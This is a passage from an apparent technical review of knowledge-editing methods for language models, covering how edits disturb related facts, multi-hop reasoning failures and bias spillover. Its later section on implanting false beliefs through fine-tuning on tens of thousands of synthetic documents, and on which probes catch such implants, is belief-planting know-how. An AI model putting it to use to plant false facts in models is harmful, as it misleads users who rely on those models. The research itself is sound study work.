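C₀ is the same kind of key statistic as ROME's C, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update protects old knowledge. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, while ROME forces the new value exactly. MEMIT also spreads the update over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, 96.7% of MEMIT's edits had succeeded, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied repeatedly. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6% with MEMIT and to 0.9% with ROME.

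But MEMIT still takes its keys from names. If one batch changes both Maria's citizenship and her profession, the two edits have the same key k but need different values, v₁ and v₂. If we ignore old knowledge, the W that minimises ‖Wk − v₁‖² + ‖Wk − v₂‖² gives Wk = (v₁ + v₂)/2, the average of the two values, which may produce neither fact.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, replaces the balance between old and new with a stricter rule. It samples 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, stacks their keys in a matrix K₀, and finds the directions that these keys hardly use, meaning the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. A matrix P projects every update onto those directions, so that, apart from the small error from the cut-off,

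(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The values for all the sampled facts stay the same, however large the edit. The full update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the update small. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the new facts prevailed in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% with MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly reproduced AlphaEdit's success rates on the original models. The method stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. Its advantage did not carry over evenly to newer model families. They point out that the guarantee covers one fixed sample of knowledge and assumes the editor has found the right key.

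### Why protecting Maria's other facts would block the edit

Adding the keys of Maria's other facts to K₀ cannot protect those facts for prompts that begin with her name. In the example, the edit must add (−3, 4) to the value for the key (1, 0), but protecting her birthplace requires leaving the value for that same key unchanged.

If other words come before Maria's name, the keys for her two facts differ slightly, and one matrix can change her citizenship while keeping her birthplace. To leave the output for the birthplace key (0.9, 0.44) unchanged, every row of the update must be a multiple of (0.44, −0.9), which is at right angles to that key. Only 0.44 of the citizenship key lies along this direction, so the update has to be about 2.3 times as large. The stranger's key lies almost entirely along it, so her value now moves by 10, twice as far as the edit moves Maria's. With only two dimensions,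 no update could protect the stranger's value as well and still change Maria's citizenship.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an edit would rarely disturb a given stranger's facts this much. But the keys of Maria's other facts, in several wordings, could be combined to reproduce nearly all of k\*. AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates would then prevent most of the edit.

Protecting earlier edits causes the same conflict. Suppose a first edit changed Maria's profession and a second has to change her value by r. If we ignore the size penalty, AlphaEdit minimises ‖Δk − r‖² for the new fact plus ‖Δk‖² for the old one, which gives Δk = r/2. The second edit makes only half the required change, and that half also disturbs her profession.

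### Several edits to one person

CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, which makes it a poor test of such conflicts. To test them, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built the S2RKE benchmark in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. It has 22,064 records on 4,503 subjects and covers 43 relations, with 3 to 13 facts per subject and an average of 4.9.

The experiments covered six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, and each test was repeated 30 times with different facts. The edits in a test either all concerned the same subject or each concerned a different one. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN, which alters individual neurons, showed little difference between the two conditions, but they were generally less effective to begin with.

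Duan and colleagues compared sequences of edits in which the first and last edits had the same subject with sequences in which the subjects differed. The first edit scored much lower when the last one had the same subject, so later edits were damaging earlier ones. The researchers then made pairs of edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and measured the cosine similarity between the two keys. When both facts were about the same subject, the similarity approached 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed.

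The arithmetic above predicts this result, but the experiment does not show that the shared key is the cause, because two facts about one person also share a name, a topic and a value from which later layers read both facts. S2RKE tests edited facts against one another, so it does not measure damage to unedited facts about Maria.

### Editors that separate one person's facts

MEMIT-Merge, which *Beyond the Covariance Trap* examines, avoids the averaging problem by grouping the edits by subject and finding a single value that makes all of a person's new facts come out right. This value works for the sentences used in the edit but is fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues added random noise to the value and measured how much the model tolerated before its accuracy dropped below a threshold such as 90%. The limit averaged 92.9 for single edits and 23.3 for joint ones. Rewording the prompt as a question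 or an instruction shifted the value by about 26.1, enough to lose the new facts. Part of that shift came from C, which is supposed to protect other knowledge but also amplifies small differences between keys. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4.

Those experiments concern the facts being edited. For Maria's remaining facts, the more relevant question is whether an editor can change her value in a direction that only citizenship depends on. DiKE, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tries to find one with an extra network. The network takes the hidden states for the subject and the relation and splits the subject's state into two vectors, one related to the fact under edit and one unrelated to it. Training requires that the related vector alone lets the model predict that fact, that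 the unrelated vector alone lets it predict the subject's other facts, and that the two together reconstruct the original state. An edit then changes only the related vector, and the weight update becomes

W′ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹Δ_MEMIT

W₃ is the part of the extra network that extracts the unrelated vector from the subject's state. The factor in front of MEMIT's update shrinks changes in the directions that W₃ uses. The key still comes from the name alone, so DiKE separates facts only on the value side.

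Zhang and colleagues also built FINE-KED, a test of same-subject facts. The table gives average scores on it as percentages. Even the unedited models score below 100, presumably because they have not learned all the facts. MEMIT-C is a version of MEMIT that also writes several of the subject's other facts back in with each edit.

| Editor | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.8 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
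| ROME | 49.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT-C | 49.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 55.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

On LLaMA-3, ROME lowers the score on the same person's other facts by 27.9 points, and DiKE lowers it by 10.3, almost two thirds less. On GPT2-XL, DiKE's drop is only about a third smaller than ROME's. AlphaEdit does worse than MEMIT on two of the three models, although it protects sampled knowledge. Writing the other facts back in helps a little on the larger models, as expected when all the facts share the same key and interfere with each other.

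Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, attribute most of the disturbance to other facts to the search for v\*. They compared how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer before and after a ROME edit. The name's contribution rose sharply, while that of the words expressing the relation rose much less. The optimisation had linked "Maria Keller" to "Japan" largely regardless of whether the prompt was about citizenship.

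The CPA method keeps ROME's key and update formula and changes only how it finds the value. It first searches for a hidden state at the end of the relation's words, in a later layer, that makes the model answer "Japan". It then searches for a value at the name that reproduces that hidden state when the model runs normally. The new country therefore has to reach the answer through the part of the model that processes the relation.

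| Model | ROME | ROME with CPA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 45.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-J | 52.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.9% | 84.5% |

These scores measure whether the model keeps the new object out of its answers about the subject's other relations, for example whether it avoids answering "Japan" when asked where Maria was born. The same change raised AlphaEdit's score from 65.0% to 88.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. It also lowered the edit success rate on that model, from 99.8% to 96.2% for ROME and from 100% to 92.0% for AlphaEdit.

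Moving the edit away from the name is riskier. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) introduced RETS, which edits at the last token of the relation and adds constraints to tie the change to the subject. In the tests for *Causal Path Alignment*, RETS raised the same score on GPT-J from ROME's 52.8% to 81.5%, but specificity for other subjects fell from 79.3% to 61.4%, and the text became less fluent. The loss of specificity would be expected from an address based on "is a citizen of", since everyone's citizenship shares it. SUIT, from Park and colleagues, removes the part of the key that many subjects share, which helps separate Maria from other people but cannot separate her citizenship from her birthplace.

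In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still listed interference between several relations of one subject among these editors' unsolved problems.

### How much of the damage comes from the editor

Before any edit, "Maria Keller is a citizen of" and "Maria Keller was born in" produce the same key and the same value at her name, yet the model completes the first with "Austria" and the second with "Graz". So the model must separate the two facts in later layers, which combine the value with the relation. ROME edits the weights before that separation, using a key that identifies only her name. If the edit disturbs her other facts, that is weak evidence that the model cannot keep a person's facts apart.

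CPA gives more direct evidence that it can. It uses the same key, layer and formula as ROME and still avoids more than two thirds of ROME's leaks on Qwen2.5-7B. So a shared key exposes Maria's other facts to the edit, but most of the harm on that model depends on which value the editor writes. DiKE supports the same conclusion. Only 1.39% of the subjects in FINE-KED also appeared in the training data for DiKE's extra network, so what the network learned about separating relations must mostly carry over to new subjects.

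*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports that, for two facts about the same subject, the changes in value that would make each new fact more likely were almost at right angles, with cosines of roughly 0.04 to 0.08. Liu, Si and colleagues treat this as an obstacle, because few values make several new facts likely at once. But it means that a small step towards one new fact hardly affects the other, which also fits with the facts being stored separately along different directions. Only large steps, such as those ROME takes, should disturb the other fact.

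ROME's edits are so strong that they seem to suppress the old fact instead of replacing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, but gave the new answers 0.87 after ROME's edits. They then trained a single mask that sets 4.5 to 15.3% of an edited layer's weights to zero, depending on the model and editor. The mask made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82% of the edits not used to train it, with both ROME and MEMIT. One mask cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions it wasn't trained on, so the old facts must still have been in the model. According to the paper, the edit writes an exaggerated signal at the name, and later layers attend to it so heavily that they no longer retrieve the original fact.

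The cause of the remaining damage is less clear. DiKE still loses 10 to 16 points on the three models, and CPA still leaks in 8 to 28% of cases. Some of this may happen because facts share directions in the value, as birthplace and citizenship plausibly would when one is good evidence for the other. Better editors may reduce the damage further, and these experiments did not test models larger than 14 billion parameters.

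## Why facts that follow from the edit stay unchanged

The shared key explains why editing Maria Keller's citizenship disturbs the model's recall of her birthplace, but not why a model that now names Japan as her country gives the wrong city when asked for the capital of the country she is a citizen of. One possibility is that models store facts in isolation, so changing one never changes the facts that depend on it. Single facts about people would then be easy to separate in storage. The other possibility is that the model can work out what follows from the new fact, but the editor writes that fact in a form the model cannot use.

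### Two-hop questions in MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned this failure into a standard test, *MQuAKE*. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next, and kept only the chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They then changed one or more facts in each chain and asked the model for the entity at the end without naming those in between. Each case words the question in three ways and counts as correct if the model answers at least one of them correctly.

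Before any edit, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly, although it could recall every fact they required. It answered 7.4% correctly after ROME's edits and 7.0% after MEMIT's. The edits had mostly worked, since with MEMIT the model could recall every individual fact in the new chain in 91.3% of cases. On a second set, built from real changes between 2021 and 2023 such as new heads of government, both editors scored 0.3%, compared with 34.3% for the unedited model. Letting the model write out intermediate steps before its answer (chain-of-thought) raised ROME's score on the first set only to 19.9%.

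Zhong and colleagues concluded that these editors hard-code a fact instead of giving the model new knowledge. Their method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in an external list and leaves the weights unchanged. The model splits the question into single steps, answers each one, and checks the answer against the closest entry in the list. GPT-J scored 38.9% with MeLLo, close to the 39.5% it scored with chain-of-thought before any edit. The model could still combine facts when it received the new one as text, as with in-context editing on RippleEdits.

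*DeepEdit* (2024) found that in 998 of the 3,000 cases researchers normally use from the original test, an edit from another case made the expected answer wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. The conflict matters only when a method handles edits from many cases at once, so it does not affect the scores above, which come from one case at a time.

MQuAKE's overall score combines the two kinds of question that RippleEdits separates as compositionality I and II. In the first kind, bridge questions, the edited fact comes first, as in the question about the capital of Maria's country. The fact's new object is only a link, or bridge, to an answer that is not part of the edit. In the second kind, the edited fact comes second, as in the question about Jonas's sister, and the answer is the word that the edit trained the model to produce. The combined score later made some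 methods look better than they were.

### The reversal curse

Ordinary fine-tuning can also fail to teach a model the reverse of a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They used 30 wordings of each fact but always kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model answered 96.7% of questions correctly if they gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% if they gave the name. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% on questions that gave the name and 0.0% on those that gave the description. In that last case, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reverse even slightly. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders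 did not help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name him when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals.

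The reversal curse probably accounts for some of the low scores on logical generalization. An edit that changes Maria's brother to Lukas trains the model to produce "Lukas" after her name, but it doesn't train the model to produce "Maria" when someone asks for Lukas's sister.

Later work showed that the curse depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

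A model with standard training seems to store a fact and its reverse separately, so an editor that writes only one direction will usually leave the other unchanged. This is evidence of isolated storage, but only of a narrow kind, because the separation comes from the order of words in the training text. An editor can overcome it by writing the fact in both directions, and models easily reverse a fact that is given in the prompt.

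### Whether the new fact arrives too late

Word order cannot explain the failure on Tokyo, because both steps of that question run in the usual direction. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that an unedited model works out the bridge in its early layers and only then begins the second step, in later ones. A token passes through the layers once, in order, so if the model stores the second fact only in early layers, the computation has already passed those layers by the time the bridge is ready. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a review of this research, similarly reports that models often retrieve the right bridge but do not use it in their higher layers.

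If this is the problem, editing an early layer should work best when a question uses the edited fact in its first step, and editing a late layer should work best when the question uses it in its second. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The first two columns of scores give accuracy on two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The last column gives specificity for other subjects, measured on CounterFact.

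| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The four single-layer rows fit the prediction, but the scores are low everywhere, and He and colleagues identify two further causes. First, edits in later layers work poorly when the prompt is reworded. The cosine similarity between the keys for an original and a reworded prompt falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, so ROME's update affects the reworded prompt less in later layers.

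Second, the edited model often stops at the bridge and answers "Japan" when the question asks for the capital. In one count, GPT-J gave 85 right answers after an edit at layer 5, and 121 when He and colleagues excluded the bridge from the possible answers. The unedited model gave 121 and 125. So after the layer 5 edit, the model could still mostly take the second step, but the exaggerated signal that ROME writes was overriding the result.

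The proposed remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers so that a copy is available wherever it is needed to answer the question. Six copies raised the average of the two accuracy columns from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the whole gain comes from questions in which the edited fact comes second, where the right answer is the new object itself. Specificity was 17.0%, which means the model now favors the new object for most other subjects too, so it will get some of these questions right by accident. On bridge questions, where outputting the new object, "Japan", cannot help, six copies did slightly worse than one at layer 5. The gain is therefore poor evidence that storing the fact in more places lets the model reason with it.

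### Whether the model needs practice

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines the layer diagnosis with a second one. It examines two-hop questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong although it knew both facts. In one group, the model failed whenever it had to use that question's bridge, the entity linking the two facts. The bridge was detectable at the end of the prompt in only 17.7% of these cases, compared with 67.8% for questions the model got right. When it was detectable there, it first appeared around layer 21 of 32, instead of layer 13. In a second group, the bridge usually reached the end of the prompt, but the model still did not complete the second step. Copying the bridge to the end of the prompt tended to help the first group more, and strengthening it where it already was tended to help the second.

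On this view, an edit must train the model to use the new fact, not just place it in one layer. To change a person's citizenship to Japan, CaKE fine-tunes the model on plain statements of the fact and on small puzzles. In one puzzle, three people wear red, blue and green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page mentions the person's country. The training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them in every layer.

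On MQuAKE, CaKE scored 57.3% with LLaMA3-8B, compared with 27.6% for the same kind of fine-tuning on plain statements, 17.6% for ROME and 10.1% for AlphaEdit. With the much larger LLaMA3-70B, plain fine-tuning reached 53.2%, and CaKE scored about 12 points higher. Practice seemed to have supplied the missing skill, and scores on general tests of mathematics and common sense stayed close to those of the unedited models.

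### The two-hop curse

An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt both diagnoses. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught several models invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the combined answers from the web. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the 693 chains, so the models had plenty of practice combining such facts.

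After training, the models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, because "Hay" then appears in the text and the second step becomes an ordinary question. Without written steps, their accuracy on the remaining chains was no better than chance. This result became known as the two-hop curse.

Balesni and colleagues then tested directly whether the model fails because the two facts in a chain are stored in the wrong order across its layers. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so wrong order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. To put every pair in the right order, they trained the first fact of each chain into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into the next 12. Accuracy did not improve. Adding a training term that pushed the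 hidden state at the end of "Russ's spouse" towards the token "Hay" did not help either.

The models did better when one of the two facts was real. For instance, after Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes identify who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, although it could recall about 65% of the real facts. Maria's case is of this kind because the model has already learned about Japan. The result shows that models can combine facts learned at different times without writing out the steps, so the curse is not a fixed limit of the architecture.

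Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model fails because the bridge, Hay, has two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", but the second step needs Hay as an input for looking up a birthplace. The internal state that helps the model output the name may be useless for that lookup.

One way to avoid the problem is to let the model reason in text. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason step by step from edited facts that a search tool places in its prompt. This is practical, but like other in-context editing, it shows little about how the model stores the fact.

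### Writing the bridge as the model reads it

In November 2026, Zhiyun Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested the input-and-output idea on edits to known entities and introduced an editor based on it, called LEGIBLE. The paper first separates MQuAKE questions whose answer is the edited object from those that use the new fact as a bridge to another fact. Of 300 two-hop test cases for one model, 241 end in the edited object, and plain fine-tuning gets 81 to 89% of those right. On the 213 bridge questions, plain fine-tuning scores 30% on each of three models, and CaKE scores 27 to 34%. All of CaKE's advantage over plain fine-tuning comes from questions whose answers were already in its training text, so its practice had not taught the model to use the new fact as a bridge.

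After fine-tuning, the models recall the edited fact 97 to 100% of the time and 86 to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. They answer 51 to 54% of the same questions correctly when they use their own unedited facts, so something must go wrong between the two steps.

Shi located it by patching, which means replacing one hidden state while the model runs and watching the answer. The experiment has three parts.

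1. To find where the second step reads the bridge, take an unedited model and a prompt such as "The capital of the country of citizenship of Maria Keller is". At the last token of her name, replace the hidden state with the one the model has at "Austria" in the neutral sentence "This is about Austria". On chains outside the test set, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% when Shi did it in early to middle layers, and hardly at all in late ones. Writing the entity's name in the prompt gave 22–34%. So the second step starts reading the bridge by the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, it continues until about layer 24.
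2. Next, look at the same position after an edit. If fine-tuning had written the new country there, the hidden state should have moved towards the model's usual state for "Japan". It had not. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the relative distance to the new entity was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. In most questions the state was still closer to the old entity.
3. Finally, put the right state there by hand and change nothing else. For models edited by fine-tuning, CaKE and related methods, accuracy on a fill-in version of the bridge questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% on Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller gains on the other two models. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

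The third part is the most informative because the patch supplies no new knowledge about Japan and no practice in reasoning, yet the model finds the capital about twice as often. The edited model had therefore kept both its facts about the new country and the ability to use them. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer "Japan", but the layers that look up the capital did not process "Maria's country" as Japan.

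LEGIBLE builds this correction into training. It adds two terms to the ordinary language-modelling loss L_LM:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t‖² / ‖e_t‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Maria Keller", h_t(d) is the edited model's hidden state at its last token in layer t, and e_t is the original model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Layer t is where the second step has finished reading the bridge, and the weight w is 3. Minimising L_read gives later layers a state for the description that resembles the one for the country itself. L_keep has the same form but applies to three other people. It penalises any change from the original state for "the country of citizenship of" each of them, so that the edit does not give everyone Japanese citizenship. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

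The table gives accuracy on the 213 bridge questions without chain-of-thought.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

In one case, the edit changed the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvian, and the prompt was a question about the official language of her country. The fine-tuned model output "Latvia", the model edited with CaKE output "Russian", and the model edited with LEGIBLE output "Latvian".

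About three quarters of the test questions contain none of the descriptions used in training, and LEGIBLE does about as well on them as on the rest, so the gain does not depend on familiar wording. The choice of target matters a great deal, however. Accuracy fell to 22 or 23% when Shi changed only the target, pulling the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan". This supports the distinction between a country as a word to output and a country as something to look up facts about. On the benchmark by Balesni and colleagues, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question names the real entity. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 78% on the bridge questions, against 38% for fine-tuning.

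AlphaEdit never trains on the bridge, yet its scores in the table come close to those the model gets with its own original facts. This is because AlphaEdit writes into the early layers at the person's name, where the model already keeps such facts. It does worse on the other kind of question, as its 0% on compositionality II suggested. Fine-tuning scored 76 to 80% on that test, though on only 25 to 40 questions per model. Which required updates fail therefore depends on the editor, and that would be odd if the failures came from the way the model stores its facts.

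### What the repair says about storage

The old failures on bridge questions were therefore evidence about the editors. If a model still answers "Vienna" after a fine-tuning edit, that does not show that it stores Maria's citizenship in isolation from facts about countries. When the editor writes her new country in a usable form, the model derives the capital from the facts it already stores about Japan. It does not need a separate fact about the capital of Maria's country, so the editor does not have to find and change one.

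This conclusion covers only consequences that run through a known entity. LEGIBLE does not address reversals, where the evidence for separate storage is better, and the three smaller models still answer 29 to 38% of bridge questions incorrectly after a LEGIBLE edit. For other subjects under the same relation, the models kept only 46 to 66% of their right answers after LEGIBLE, compared with 93 to 99% after AlphaEdit. An edit can therefore restore the required updates for Maria, but no method in this comparison does so as well as LEGIBLE while preserving other people's facts as well as AlphaEdit does.

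Even before any edit, models fail on almost half the bridge questions about their own facts, and Shi traces many of these failures to the same cause. Shi tested 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B knew. The author's name was readable from the hidden states in 78% of cases when the model was about to state it, but in at most 0.1% at the end of a phrase such as "the person who wrote" the work. Shi then used LEGIBLE to write facts the model already knew back into it. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second step the training had not covered rose from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. So even when a model fails to connect two facts it learned in ordinary training, the cause may be the form of the first fact rather than a barrier between the two.

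### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Two-hop questions test one narrow kind of consequence. A model that believed Maria was Japanese should also use the right passport when booking her a flight, defend the fact when someone challenges it, and notice if a biography contradicts it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this broader kind of belief in *Believe It or Not* and found that another way of writing facts into a model often produces it.

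The method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts from several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true. They include supporting reasons, likely consequences and background, which supplies context that a bare triple lacks. A language model turns these paragraphs into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tune the model being edited on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that it does not bring up the fact everywhere.

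Slocum and colleagues compared this with prompting and AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they used the best of 20 persuasive prompts for each fact. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence edits. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible events after the model's training data ended to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Some fell in between because they were false but conceivable, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A changed citizenship is closest to this middle group.

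They tested three properties.

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact where nobody mentions it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Document training and prompting both passed on most facts, and AlphaEdit did poorly.
- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives pressure. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted beliefs often collapsed. Beliefs from document training mostly held, except for the absurd ones, and longer reasoning before the answer made little difference.
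- *Internal representation* is whether the hidden states for the false fact resemble those for true ones. A simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones usually labelled the implanted fact true and the real one false, after both prompting and document training. A stricter classifier, trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them. It missed all the false events from after the training cutoff and three of the five conceivable earlier ones, but only when document training had implanted them.

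The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its designers built for simple triples, not for paragraphs cut into sentences. The success of document training is also harder to interpret, because the documents state some likely consequences of the new fact, and the model may have read part of what the tests expected it to infer. Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents drove much of the generalisation, but this could be true whether the model inferred the consequences or read them. LEGIBLE gives clearer evidence that a model can derive a consequence nobody wrote into it, while document training shows more about how widely a plausible new fact can affect a model's behaviour.

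Neither method shows that the old fact is gone. In one test, a reasoning model that had learned the false baking temperature still gave 350°F as the common advice and discussed both figures before answering 450°F.

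## Spillover onto unrelated facts and other people

ROME's arithmetic predicts that an edit to Maria Keller's citizenship will heavily disturb facts about her but barely affect facts about a stranger. In practice, edits also change a model's answers about other people and about things with no visible connection to the person edited. This could happen because the model uses the same weights for many facts, which would make it hard to remove one person cleanly. It could also happen because the editing method changes more than necessary, which a better method could avoid.

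### Edits to facts about people

In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024), Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues looked for such damage with SeeSaw-CF, a dataset of 3,516 edits to a person's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language. They edited GPT-J with fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with MEMIT alone. All five models date from 2021 to 2023 and are small by current standards.

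One set of questions covers properties that the edit should not change. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, the share of questions where the model rated the right answer as the most likely candidate.

| Edited | Tested | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
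| Field of work | Citizenship | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Citizenship | Gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Field of work | Gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

After MEMIT edits to gender, accuracy on field of work fell from 0.24 to 0.07. This is clearly spillover, since changing a person's gender doesn't change their field of work. Predicted gender hardly moved after other edits. But gender has only two possible values in this dataset, and a first name usually reveals it, so this stability doesn't show that the model stores gender more safely. There are 219 fields of work, so a much smaller disturbance can make a wrong one the top prediction.

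Many of these questions probably name people other than the edited person, although Halevy and colleagues describe them as being about that person. They count 100 questions for each gender edit but list only one wording for questions about field of work. If so, the fall to 0.07 partly measures damage to the model's knowledge of people whose facts were not edited.

On base Llama 2 and both versions of Mistral, MEMIT's gender edits lowered accuracy on field of work by 0.31 to 0.33, and its citizenship edits lowered accuracy on birthplace by 0.21 to 0.23. On the chat version of Llama 2, gender edits lowered accuracy by only 0.06, and citizenship edits didn't lower it at all. The chat model may have answered few of these questions correctly before the edits, but Halevy and colleagues give starting accuracies only for GPT-J.

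### Differences between demographic groups

Another set of questions covers people who already have the new value. If an edit changes Maria from Austrian to Japanese, these questions are about real Japanese citizens. For each of them, Halevy and colleagues subtract the probability of "Austria" from the probability of "Japan", both before and after the edit. The score is the difference after the edit minus the difference before it. A negative score means the model has become less confident in a correct answer.

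The largest losses came from MEND's citizenship edits to GPT-J. The average score was −0.22 for East Asian people, −0.10 for Black people and −0.03 for white people. By region of origin, it was −0.28 for East Asia, −0.20 for Africa and −0.02 for North America. MEMIT's clearest losses on GPT-J were instead in native language, with −0.08 for Western Europe, −0.07 for the Middle East and −0.06 for Eastern Europe. Scores for men and women differed by at most about 0.01.

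Halevy and colleagues conclude in their abstract that edited models become less confident specifically about Asian and African subjects, but this is based mainly on results from the editing method MEND. They edited the four models other than GPT-J only with MEMIT, and most of those models' scores are within a few thousandths of zero, even where the difference is statistically significant. For GPT-J edited with MEMIT, several regional scores appear with opposite signs in two tables, such as 0.11 and −0.11 for African citizenship.

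The test also misses spillover in which the model applies the new fact to everyone. For example, an edit that made the model call everyone Japanese would raise the score for real Japanese citizens. MEND's gender edits scored about +0.9 for every group, probably because the edited model was giving the new gender to nearly everyone.

### Sexist and xenophobic text

Halevy and colleagues also had GPT-J write short descriptions of people before and after MEMIT edits. Three annotators in the United States compared 252 pairs of texts and rated each of seven flaws as 1 if it was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if it was equally present in both. The table gives average ratings for the five flaws that increased significantly after at least one kind of edit.

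| Edited property | Pairs | Sexism | Xenophobia | Religion | Racism | Classism |
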